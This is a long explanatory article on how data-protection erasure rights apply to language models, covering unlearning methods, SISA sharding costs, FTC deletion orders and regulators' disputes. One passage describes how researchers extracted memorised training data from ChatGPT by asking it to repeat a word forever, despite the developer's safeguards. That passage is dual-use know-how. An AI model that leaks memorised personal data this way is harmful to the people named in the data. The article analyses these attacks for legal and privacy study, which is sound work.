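# How deployed AI models should treat personal data they must delete but still contain

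## Why a model can still hold data that must be deleted

The right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, lets a person demand that an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The duty to delete falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. This duty is easy to describe for a customer database, where someone finds the record and erases it, but much harder for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build these models from huge collections of text, some of it about private people, and a finished model keeps working after that text is deleted.

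In 2014, a rowing club published a list of members online that included the home address of Anneke Bos, a fictional resident of Utrecht. Years later, a software company copied the page, along with billions of others, into the training data for its chatbot. Bos also uploaded the record of her epilepsy treatment to the same company's health-advice app and ticked a box allowing the company to train on it. She has since moved house and regrets giving that permission. On 1 March, she asks the company to delete both items. The company could erase its copy of the page and the uploaded record that same day, but doing so would not change any of the chatbot's answers.

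### How training turns text into weights

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with whatever text a user types in. The procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Before training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. The training software then takes a batch of passages, measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that really followed, and works out for each weight which way it would have to move to make the error smaller. It moves all of them a little in that direction and fetches the next batch. In symbols, one step is

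w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), B(t))

where w(t) is the whole set of weights at step t, B(t) is the batch, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose Bos's address appears in batch 5,000. It shifts many weights by tiny amounts, mixed in with the shifts from every other passage in the batch. At step 5,001 the software computes the next gradient at those shifted weights, so its correction for an unrelated text, such as a soup recipe, differs slightly from what it would have been without the address. The same is true of every later step. Even if the company had saved the exact adjustment from batch 5,000, subtracting it at the end would not produce the model that would have existed without the address, because the later adjustments depended on it. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’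 rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, calls the contribution of each piece of data "diffuse" and notes that researchers are still working on ways to trace it.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can remove items from the training collection before training, as from a database, but cannot remove them from the model that way. Deleting the source file doesn't change the model's weights, because they are stored in a separate file and the running chatbot never opens the training text again. The deletion affects only the next model, if the company trains one on the cleaned collection. Some older and simpler kinds of model are exceptions. A support vector machine, for instance, keeps some of its training examples inside its parameters, and the CNIL says a controller can find those data and act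 on them directly.

None of this proves that anyone could get Bos's address out of the chatbot. Researchers have made models reproduce some, but not all, of their training text word for word, which is called memorisation. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data. It may fail to store an item because its capacity is limited or because of how the software happened to sample and order the text, and it may produce things that were never in the data. Finding out what a model holds therefore requires examining the model. The company cannot assume that the address is absent because nobody designed the chatbot to hold it. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, warned in a passage that Grasshoff and colleagues quote that personal data "may still remain 'absorbed' in the parameters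 of the model".

### What creates the duty

In the European Union, the duty to erase personal data comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 requires a controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies: the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for, the person has withdrawn consent, the person has made a valid objection, the controller has processed the data unlawfully, another legal obligation requires erasure, or the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child. The duty does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information, to comply with a legal obligation or carry out a public task, for public health, or for legal claims. Archiving, research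 and statistics are also exempt, but only to the extent that erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it.

Bos's health record falls under the ground of withdrawn consent. Article 7(3) lets her withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal does not make the company's earlier training unlawful, and it leads to erasure only if the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. According to the CNIL, an organisation need not keep identifying details in a dataset merely so that people can withdraw later, provided it told them so beforehand and they consented knowing this, for example after a warning that erasure from the model would not be possible.

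She never consented to anything about the address. A company that copies public web pages will usually claim a "legitimate interest" in doing so, and against that claim her tool is the right to object in Article 21 of the regulation. She has to give grounds relating to her own situation, say that a stalker once found her through that list. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling legitimate reasons to go on, or needs them for certain legal claims, as the Irish regulator explains in the Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*. If the objection succeeds, Article 17 turns it into a duty to erase. (Objections to direct marketing are simpler, with no weighing of reasons on either side.)

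Objection may soon matter even more. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German-language news site KIberblick, reports that the position includes a new article allowing developers to train and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on that basis, though lawyers have disputed it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. If the text survives, more people in Bos's position will have no consent to withdraw and will have to object and argue their case instead.

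The articles themselves are more settled than whether these duties apply to a model's weights or only to the files. The CNIL holds that they apply to the model unless it is anonymous, and that large language models trained on public sources generally are not. It also lets the controller weigh the cost of acting against the sensitivity of the data, so a controller may in principle refuse a public figure who asks for erasure from a model that is very expensive to retrain. Bos has a stronger case because she is not a public figure and data about epilepsy is sensitive. Bogen and colleagues wrote earlier that the application of Article 17 to models was still under debate.

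California's legislature has addressed this point in its definition of personal information. An amendment, AB 1008, lists "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information" among the formats such information can take. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2024), described that wording in a July 2024 draft, and *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, a commentary from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, quotes it from the enacted bill. The wording helps Bos less than it seems to, because it covers only systems that can output personal information, and a company with a very good filter might argue that its system can output nothing about her.

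### How long the controller has

Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, and Article 12(3) gives the controller one month from receiving a request to tell the person what action it has taken. The controller may take two further months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, as long as it informs the person of the extension. Bos must therefore receive an answer by 1 April, or by 1 June if the controller extends the deadline. The CNIL accepts that the extent of the retraining may justify an extension.

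If she had lived in California, the company would have had 45 days from receiving a verifiable request, and could have extended that once by another 45 if it notified her. Section 1798.130 of the state's privacy statute sets this limit, in the copy that a law firm publishes as Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*. The implementing rules, CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), specify calendar days, with a maximum of 90. They use business days only for the ten within which a company must confirm that it has received the request. Bogen and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as 45 business days, extendable to 90, which would move the final deadline for a request received on 1 March from the end of May to July.

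California's right is also narrower. It covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which would include the record Bos uploaded but probably not the address the company copied from a club's website. It also has exceptions for security, debugging, free speech and internal uses the consumer would reasonably expect.

To comply, a business must permanently erase the information from its existing systems, de-identify it, or aggregate it. It may leave archived and backup copies alone until it restores them or next uses them commercially, but a chatbot that serves customers every day would be hard to classify as a backup. The statute counts information as aggregate only if nobody could reasonably link it to a particular consumer or household, so a developer can't successfully argue that training has aggregated a record the model can reproduce with the name attached.

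### Removal and suppression

Suppose the company accepts that it must do something about the model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that researchers and policymakers often treat as one under the name "machine unlearning".

Removal means producing a model whose weights the data did not influence. The straightforward way is to take Bos's items out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. Some methods organise the original training so that the developer later has to repeat only part of it, with the same guarantee. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and a company cannot apply it to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

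Suppression keeps information out of a system's outputs without guaranteeing that it has left the weights. Output filters, which sit outside the model and check its answers, blocking or altering some of them, are a form of suppression. So are refusals, in which the model does not give the information. Most published unlearning methods for generative AI are also suppression, because they alter the weights to make certain answers less likely, with no guarantee about what remains. Bogen and colleagues think these methods resemble alignment, the further training developers use to steer a model's behaviour, more than they resemble unlearning.

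Suppressing personal data does not remove it from a model. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who bypasses the filter, or runs the same weights without it, is using the original model. The filter may even need a stored copy of Bos's old address to recognise it in an answer.

A model may also produce personal data that was removed from its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every copy of a phone number and retrains the model from scratch. The new model may still generate that number from the other phone numbers and general patterns it learned. Retraining probably makes this less likely, but it cannot rule it out.

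A string of digits that happens to match somebody's phone number does little harm if nothing connects it to a name. In another of their examples, which is more troubling, the developer has retrained the model without a person's data, but the collection still contains people who resemble that person. A user supplies some facts about the person in the prompt, perhaps public ones, and the model infers the person's health from what it learned about the others. If someone mentioned that Bos had to stop driving for a year and takes a certain drug, a model that had never processed her record could answer "epilepsy". Retraining also excludes only the copies of the data that the company finds. If another website had copied the members' list and the company missed that page, the retrained model would still have trained on her address.

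How much these gaps matter depends on Bos's complaint. If she objects to the company using her record without permission, a filter doesn't address her objection. Bogen and colleagues accept that, in that case, an inference drawn from data the company processed with proper consent might not wrong her. If she objects to strangers learning that she has epilepsy, retraining alone may not help.

### The model and the system around it

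When Bos types her own name into the chatbot and her old address appears, the model does not necessarily contain that address. The chatbot is a system with the model as one component, and other components can add text before the model answers. A web search may have fetched the rowing club's page a second earlier. Or the operator may have attached a database from which the software picks relevant documents and places them in the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The CNIL warns against assuming that the model itself holds the data in such cases, and adds that a correct-looking answer may also come from correlations the model learned from other people's data.

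The difference determines what the company should do and sometimes whether Bos has written to the right company. If the address is in an attached database, the database's operator can delete her row. If a third party added the database, she must send her request to that party. If the address came from a live search, the page is still online and retraining the model won't remove it, so her complaint should go to the club or the search engine.

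The difference also affects what a filter can achieve. The CNIL considers output controls most robust when a company applies them to the system, where they can catch text from any component. But a filter protects only the system it is part of. If another firm obtains the same weights and builds its own product on them, it gets any of Bos's data they contain but not the filter, unless the developer supplies one and the firm installs it. Grasshoff and colleagues call such derived models "models in the dark", because neither the person nor, often, the original developer knows where they all are.

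By 1 June, the company may well have erased the web page and the health record, cleaned its database and answered Bos's letter, while the chatbot still runs on weights trained on both. The interval between the moment the duty arises and the moment no model in use contains the data could last longer than every deadline above, and people disagree about what the company owes her in the meantime. The strictest view is that the company has not complied until it replaces the chatbot with a model that her data never influenced. Others hold that blocking outputs is enough, because the law should protect her from other people learning her address and her illness. A compromise, close to the CNIL's advice, accepts blocking until the next retraining, which must then leave her data out. Some would have the company edit the weights at once with approximate unlearning, which changes the existing model so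 that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen her data.

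## The view that only removal from the model counts

On the strictest view, the company is in breach until it replaces the chatbot, even if a filter reliably hides Bos's address and health record in the meantime. Its supporters compare the filter to ticking "do not display" beside her name in a customer database, which nobody would accept as deletion because the data is still there. They see no reason to ask less of a company because it chose a form of storage that is hard to edit.

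### The legal case

Germany's data protection authorities, acting jointly as the Datenschutzkonferenz, support part of this view. Their guidance on using AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), says that suppressing unwanted outputs with a downstream filter is "nicht generell eine Löschung" (not generally an erasure) under Article 17, because the data behind the suppressed answer may still be available to the model in a form that can be linked to a person. According to the guidance, a controller that erases personal data must make it permanently impossible to restore that link. Since an operator can switch a filter off, it is hard to see how a filter alone could meet this standard.

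Still, the guidance supports the strict view less than that passage suggests. "Nicht generell" ("not generally") allows for cases in which a filter would be enough, though the authorities describe none, and they add that filters can help protect the people an output concerns. They also accept that controllers can achieve permanent erasure in different ways depending on the application, and they do not single out retraining from scratch. A company that edited its model instead of retraining it could cite the same page in its defence. The authorities also wrote mainly for organisations that use AI products, such as a clinic that buys a chatbot, and only indirectly for the developers who train them.

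The campaign group Privacy International goes further. Its *PI submission to EDPB on AI models*, sent to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) before the Board's December 2024 opinion, questions whether filters are adequate. The submission also objects to developers using machine unlearning and similar methods to meet their duties to people, because it considers such technology "untested, unproven and uncertain". Without filters or unlearning, a developer can retrain the model or avoid training on personal data to begin with. The argument fits Bos's address better than her health record. Part of it doesn't apply to the health record, because Privacy International assumes that developers had no adequate legal basis for training, and she had consented.

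In *Algorithms that forget*, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) argue, in a passage that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, that a request for full retraining "has a legal basis in Art. 17" and that controllers should carry it out. They reason that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee. Grasshoff and colleagues say that exact unlearning also has a formal guarantee, so the argument, if it works, probably entitles Bos to the guarantee but lets the company choose the procedure. In *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, Shrishak (2025) also calls retraining without the person's data an effective way to implement the right to erasure.

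The wording of Article 17 gives this view some further support. Its list of exceptions does not include expense. The article's second paragraph mentions cost, but only as a limit on the steps a controller that has made the data public must take to tell other controllers about a request. A strict reader can infer that the drafters deliberately made no such allowance for erasure itself. The French regulator disagrees and lets controllers weigh the cost of retraining.

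### The argument from consent

The legal case rests on a simpler argument that if the company wronged Bos by using her record without permission, hiding the outputs does not end the use. She has withdrawn the consent she gave by ticking a box, yet the company still earns money from a model that her record helped to shape. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that people lose meaningful control over how others represent and remember them when their data keeps informing a model's behaviour, even indirectly. This objection would apply even if a filter worked perfectly, because it doesn't depend on a stranger learning that Bos has epilepsy.

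Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, which gives the company a decent defence. It can argue that she agreed to training, that training ended long before 1 March, and that the chatbot is only the result. It can compare its weights to the average patient age published by a hospital, which the hospital doesn't have to recalculate when a patient later withdraws from the study.

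Whether they do depends on what the weights contain. The GDPR's definition of processing covers storing and using personal data as well as collecting it. If someone can get Bos's record out of the weights, the company is storing that record for as long as it keeps them. Article 7(3) does not protect storage that continues after she withdraws consent. The strict side therefore doesn't need to settle the harder question of whether the chatbot "uses" her record when it answers an unrelated question.

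The position reverses if nobody can get personal data out of the weights. At the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB (2024) considered when a model counts as anonymous. In slides from the following April, the EDPB (2025) secretariat said that if a developer anonymises a model before deploying it, the GDPR does not apply to that model, and even unlawful training should not affect its later operation, "but the bar is high". A company that trained lawfully, with consent, should be in at least as good a position.

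So it matters whether Bos is complaining that the model contains her record or that the company used the record to make the model. European law gives her a good argument on the first complaint, provided the record is in the model. Her argument is much weaker if the model retained nothing about her and her data only made it very slightly more capable. Many people will feel that she has a grievance even then, but it is about who profits from her data, and erasure is a strange remedy for that. American regulators have been more willing to act on this second grievance.

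### Orders to delete models in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to delete models in 2019. The company was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users under false pretences. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes the order, which required the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part," from it. Nobody had to show that the algorithms still contained anyone's details.

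The FTC used similar wording against the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and against the company formerly called Weight Watchers in 2022, over data from children. In 2023 it did so against the education platform Edmodo and the camera maker Ring, though Ring could keep models that were technically infeasible to delete. In 2024 it did so against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over a face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. The most recent orders Wilf-Townsend describes are from January 2025, against the location-data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics.

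Two of the cases resemble Bos's, and the FTC treated them differently. Everalbum let users believe that deactivating their accounts deleted their photos, and it trained face recognition models on users' photos. The FTC ordered it to destroy the models within ninety days, and it reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). According to the FTC, Amazon used children's recordings to train Alexa and deceived parents about deleting them. But the 2023 order let Amazon keep its existing models and only barred it from using deleted recordings to build or improve models.

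The main argument for deleting the model is deterrence. As Wilf-Townsend explains it, a company usually wants data to build something, so an order to delete only the data comes after the company has got what it wanted. A large enough fine could deter just as well, but courts struggle to put a price on lost privacy, and a company that pays once can keep using the model. Deleting the model also ends any harm it is still doing.

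More recently the FTC seems somewhat less willing to do this. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match, having alleged that OkCupid broke its own privacy promises by sharing millions of users' personal data with an outside company. The FTC says the settlement prohibits the companies from misrepresenting their privacy policies. The outside company, Clarifai, had trained facial recognition models on the photos it received in 2014, but the FTC had not accused it of any wrongdoing. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai said in April that it had deleted 3 million photos and any models trained on them. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, and news of the deletion came from a congresswoman's office, which was relaying the company's assurance.

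FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference on 30 March that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported the same day that deletion might fall out of use as a remedy.

These orders show that regulators can make a company give up a model, at least a fairly small and specialised one. None of the deletion orders Wilf-Townsend describes involved a general-purpose chatbot. As of 2025, no court had ruled on the remedy and no company had challenged the FTC's authority to impose it. The orders also punish companies for deceiving people or obtaining data improperly. Bos's company did neither with her health record, so she would be asking for the same remedy without the misconduct that justified it.

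### What removal requires

Retraining from scratch without Bos's two items is simple in principle, but Shrishak points out that it assumes the developer still has the training data and has recorded where each item came from. The method works well for a small model but is very expensive for a large one. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023.

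Exact unlearning is an attempt to get the same guarantee for less. The best-known version, SISA, stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" and comes from Bourtoule and colleagues, who published it in 2021. Following the descriptions by Shrishak and by Gogineni (2025), in *Machine Unlearning*, a company with 20 shards would proceed like this:

1. It divides the training data into 20 equal parts, the shards, and puts each item in exactly one of them.
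2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models exchange nothing during training, so an item in shard 8 can influence only model 8.
3. It divides each shard into slices, say ten. Model 8 trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on until it has all ten, and the company saves a copy of the weights after each stage.
4. To answer a user, the system runs all 20 models and combines their predictions, for instance by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible next token.
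5. When someone asks for deletion, the company looks up the shard and slice that hold the item, deletes it, goes back to the last copy saved before that slice came in, and retrains that one model from there.

Isolation is what makes this exact. The other 19 models never came into contact with Bos's address, so the company can keep them unchanged.

Without slices, deleting one record means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data, which takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain every model. Slices can reduce this. Suppose Bos's record was in slice 7 of its shard. The company keeps the first six stages and repeats the last four, which train on 7, 8, 9 and 10 slices. That is 34 of the shard's 55 slices' worth of training, or about 3% of the full computation. The company must also destroy the old copies from stages 7 to 10, since her record influenced those too. If her record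 had been in slice 1, the company would have to repeat all ten stages, so slicing would save no computation.

The saving shrinks quickly when requests pile up. If the company dealt with each request as it came, 20 of them would cost as much as training the whole system again, and 100 would cost five times as much. It could wait and handle them in batches, because two requests that fall in the same shard need only one retraining. But if requests fall on shards at random, few shards escape for long. The average number that *n* requests hit is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which gives the following, again ignoring slices:

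| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

A hundred requests is very few for a chatbot with millions of users. Even Bos's single letter would probably require retraining two shards, because her address and her health record have only a one in twenty chance of being in the same one. If a second website had copied the rowing club's list, that copy would count as a separate item and might be in a third shard.

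Shrishak suggests getting round this by putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted into the same shard. That could work well for records from the health app, which the company knows are personal and stores with names attached. A batch of a hundred deletion requests would then require retraining only one shard. The approach works less well for web pages, because someone would first have to separate the pages that mention private people from those that don't.

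Using more shards would also mean less computation for each deletion, but it would reduce quality. Each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the text, and language models generally get worse with less text. The system must also run all 20 models for every answer. The tradeoff is much better for some simpler kinds of AI. Shrishak reports effective exact methods for decision trees and for recommender systems that compare a customer with similar customers.

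### Who bears the cost

None of this helps with the chatbot already running, because the company trained it in one piece. At best the company could restart from a copy saved just before batch 5,000, where her address first appeared, but if training ran to a million batches, that would save only half a per cent of the work. Her health record might be easier to remove. If the company used records from the app only in a short final round of training, it could go back to the weights from before that round and repeat only the round, without her record. Some developers keep updating a model with new data. Grasshoff and colleagues observe that each version then depends on all its predecessors, and a request against one version affects every later one.

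Defenders of the strict view answer that the developer is responsible for the problem, because it could have sharded the data or left personal data out and chose not to. Privacy International argues that designers of new technology who cannot uphold people's rights should not get permission "just for the sake of innovation". This is persuasive as a rule for models that nobody has built yet, but deletion would still be expensive even if those models were sharded. If a sharded system cost the $78 million estimated for GPT-4, retraining a single shard to remove one person's address would cost $3.9 million.

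If the company switched the chatbot off on 1 March until a new model was ready, all the other users, who had no say in how the company trained it, would lose it because of two items among billions. If the company leaves it on and accepts that it is in breach, the users keep their service, but much then depends on the penalty. Wilf-Townsend warns that a company will probably keep using a valuable model if using it does not itself lead to a fine. The strict view therefore requires either a shutdown, which seems disproportionate here, or a penalty that grows until the company retrains.

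Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one improper item is enough to require deleting the whole model, even if that item contributed nothing to it. Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts ask how culpable the company was, how deletion would affect the person, the company and third parties, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. Under that test, a face recogniser built mostly from misused photos would probably have to be deleted, while a chatbot trained on one health record with permission would probably be kept. Hutson and colleagues also want the remedy to match the gravity of the harm. A strict reader can reply that Bos is exercising a right, and that the right is worth little if she can use it only when doing so costs the company little.

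Deletion may also harm other patients. According to Shrishak, some groups are more likely than others to ask for deletion, and minorities are harmed more because the data contains fewer examples of them. If enough people with epilepsy withdrew their records, the health app could become less reliable for those who remained. Shrishak therefore recommends checking a model's accuracy for each group after a deletion.

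### What removal does not protect against

Suppose the company pays to retrain the model and deploys the new version. That resolves the complaint about consent, but the new model could still infer her illness, so she may not be protected from other people's curiosity.

Removal can create a new risk. Grasshoff and colleagues describe attacks in which someone who saved a model's answers before unlearning asks the same questions afterward and looks for changes. In past studies this made it easier to tell whether a given record had been in the training data, and in some cases attackers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. Both exact and approximate unlearning methods are open to such attacks. The changes may be especially easy to detect with SISA, because the company has changed only one model out of 20. A full retraining on a fresh collection of text would change so much else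 that Bos's two items would probably be harder to pick out.

Hutson and colleagues recommend that providers use exact methods for requests with legal weight and lighter filters for everyday safety. Even a company that took the strictest view of its duty to Bos would probably want a filter after retraining, in case the chatbot found her old address on the web or guessed her diagnosis.

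## The view that blocking outputs is enough

A company that takes this view leaves the weights unchanged and stops the chatbot from revealing Bos's address or diagnosis to any user. Two independent arguments support counting that as full compliance with her request. The first is that blocking is enough even if the model holds her data, because the EU's Court of Justice has let Google hide links to a page while the page stays online. The second is that weights don't hold personal data, so the model contains nothing to erase. Industry statements tend not to separate the two arguments, although they fail for different reasons.

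### The analogy with search engines

A Google search for Mario Costeja González's name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about a property auction to recover his social security debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google was a controller in its own right and might have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and kept them online. The judges worried that searching a person's name gives any user an organised overview of that person's life that would otherwise be very hard to assemble.

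In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the French regulator wanted Google to hide the links on every version of its search engine worldwide. The Court held that EU law requires this only on the versions for the member states, but that Google must also take measures that prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding the links through another version.

The German digital industry association BVDW, which has more than 600 member companies, wants regulators to treat chatbots the same way. Its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) proposes that a person who can credibly show that a model reproduces her data in a particular output should have that output suppressed. The model would stay the same. The association argues that most of the harm can happen at the output stage and that protection works best there.

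The comparison is stronger than it may look, because a search engine keeps its own index of what other people's pages contain. The Court did not make Google delete anything from that index, so someone who searched for the auction instead of the name could still reach the notices. A controller can therefore sometimes satisfy an erasure request by blocking one way of finding data it still holds. Bos's old address fits this pattern fairly well as long as the rowing club's page is online, because she fears a stranger typing in her name.

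But the notices stayed online because a newspaper had published them, and newspapers have their own claim to freedom of expression. Costeja González could take up the original with the publisher. Only the company is responsible for what its weights contain, because it chose the training data, built the model and sells access to it. Nobody has an independent interest in keeping Bos's address there. Also, if the club takes the page down, Google's software will drop it from the index after a later visit, whereas the weights will still contain whatever the model learned from it in training.

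The analogy fails almost completely for the health record, because Bos gave it directly to the company and no publisher ever put it on a public page. If anything, the company is in the newspaper's position, but without a newspaper's reasons for keeping the material available.

BVDW's procedure is also harder on Bos than the one for search engines. Anyone can search for their own name on Google and read the results. A chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, so Bos could ask ten times without seeing her data and still not know whether another user will see it. And if the company strictly followed *Google v CNIL*, it could leave the filter off for users outside the EU.

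### The claim that weights hold no personal data

The best-known version of the other argument comes from Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) starts with how a model breaks up text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes four tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that reflect how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The authority argues that neither the tokens nor these relationships are about any particular Mia Müller.

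The authority then compares tokens with what the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of those points to a specific person or to something that belongs to one. The authority concludes that storing a language model is not processing of personal data, so nobody can demand access to the model, correction of it or erasure from it. People keep those rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Training must still comply with the law, but a breach during training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

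On this view, Bos could require the company to delete the copied page and the uploaded record and to stop the chatbot from giving out either, but she could not ask for more. The authority treats this blocking as necessary, and advises organisations that run a model to keep the developer's safeguards against extraction and add their own filters.

BVDW takes the same position a year later, adding that Danish and Norwegian regulators share it. It also says that erasing something from a finished model is impossible. Impossibility would not excuse a company if the model did hold personal data. In May 2024, a task force of EU regulators on ChatGPT wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

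The argument about tokens is weak. No single letter in a text file is about anyone, yet a file with Bos's address in it contains personal data. The HmbBfDI anticipates something like this objection and replies that a model is unlike an encrypted file, because no key will restore the whole training set. That is true, but under the law one recoverable address would be enough for the model to contain personal data.

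The Müller example is also incomplete, because the prediction depends on more than the previous token. Given "Anneke Bos, member of the rowing club, lives at", a model that has memorised the members' list will assign a high probability to the right street and a low one to every other street in Utrecht. This pattern holds for exactly one person, so it is not a general pattern of Dutch.

The HmbBfDI has a better argument, based on how EU law defines personal data. Information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, which excludes illegal means and disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI accepts that researchers have made models reproduce training data, but says they mostly did so through targeted attacks on fine-tuned models (models trained further for a specific task). It says such attacks take expertise and may be illegal in Germany.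 The attacker would also need the original training data to tell a memorised address from an invented one.

A researcher needs that kind of proof to publish, but a stalker can check an address by going there. So whether blocking outputs is enough depends largely on how hard it is to extract personal data from a model, which researchers have measured.

The paper met a mixed reception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's bills on personal information in AI models, told Bloomberg Tax it was "fascinating" that anyone would say the models store no private data. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) opened the consultation that BVDW answered, starting from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

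### What researchers have got out of models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages. They chose 1,800 using statistical signs of memorisation and checked them against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. GPT-2 had reproduced 604 of the 1,800 from its training data. Of those 604, 46 named individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private people.

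Some of the memorised strings came from a single document, but a string can occur many times within one document. In one file that repeatedly listed web links, the largest version of GPT-2 had fully memorised the links that occurred at least 33 times. Bos's address occurred only once on the rowing club's page, so this result does not show that a model would memorise it.

GPT-2 was a research model without the training that makes a chatbot decline requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to produce other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. The team compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted only long verbatim matches. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct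 training passages. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal details contained memorised ones. The HmbBfDI objects that the $200 leaves out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the text. That is a fair objection to the price, but the details still came out through the ordinary interface despite the developer's safeguards.

These results are hard to reconcile with BVDW's claim that almost all of the few documented cases involve celebrities or very common phrases, and that no real-world evidence shows a relevant risk for private information that appears only marginally in the training data. The association also cites Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.X models, which by BVDW's account found a memorisation rate of around 0.2% and no personal information in the memorised outputs. That report is more recent and rather reassuring, but 0.2% of a billion pages would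 still be two million pages. Tests of this kind also usually check whether a model continues a passage in the original words, so a model that gave Bos's address in a sentence of its own would pass.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They trained hundreds of small models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, some of them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Models trained on ordinary text memorised it until they were full. As the data grew further, they stored less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns.

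If the same figure holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it can store about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is an average of 0.002 bits per token, or about one bit per 500-token page, so it can't have memorised most of its training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, cites the 3.6-bit estimate in arguing that courts are too quick to treat models as copies. But a model doesn't use its capacity evenly across that data. Identifying one of the roughly eight million homes in the Netherlands takes about 23 bits, less than a billionth of the total, so the model has room for Bos's address.

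Any large model will hold widely repeated facts about famous people, such as a prime minister's birthplace, which appears on thousands of pages. Data about someone mentioned only once probably can't be recovered in most cases, but none of these studies rules it out for a given person. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) reads the law consistently with this evidence. In its view, a model contains only the few personal data that it memorised because they occurred often, and the prompt works as a key to them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key has to be decided for each application.

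Bos's health records, the more sensitive of her two items, may also be more likely than her address to have stayed in the weights. Her address was one line in billions of pages. If the company used the app's health records for fine-tuning, the model was trained on them in a much smaller collection, perhaps several times over, and the HmbBfDI concedes that extraction has worked on fine-tuned models.

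### Two courts on whether weights contain a copy

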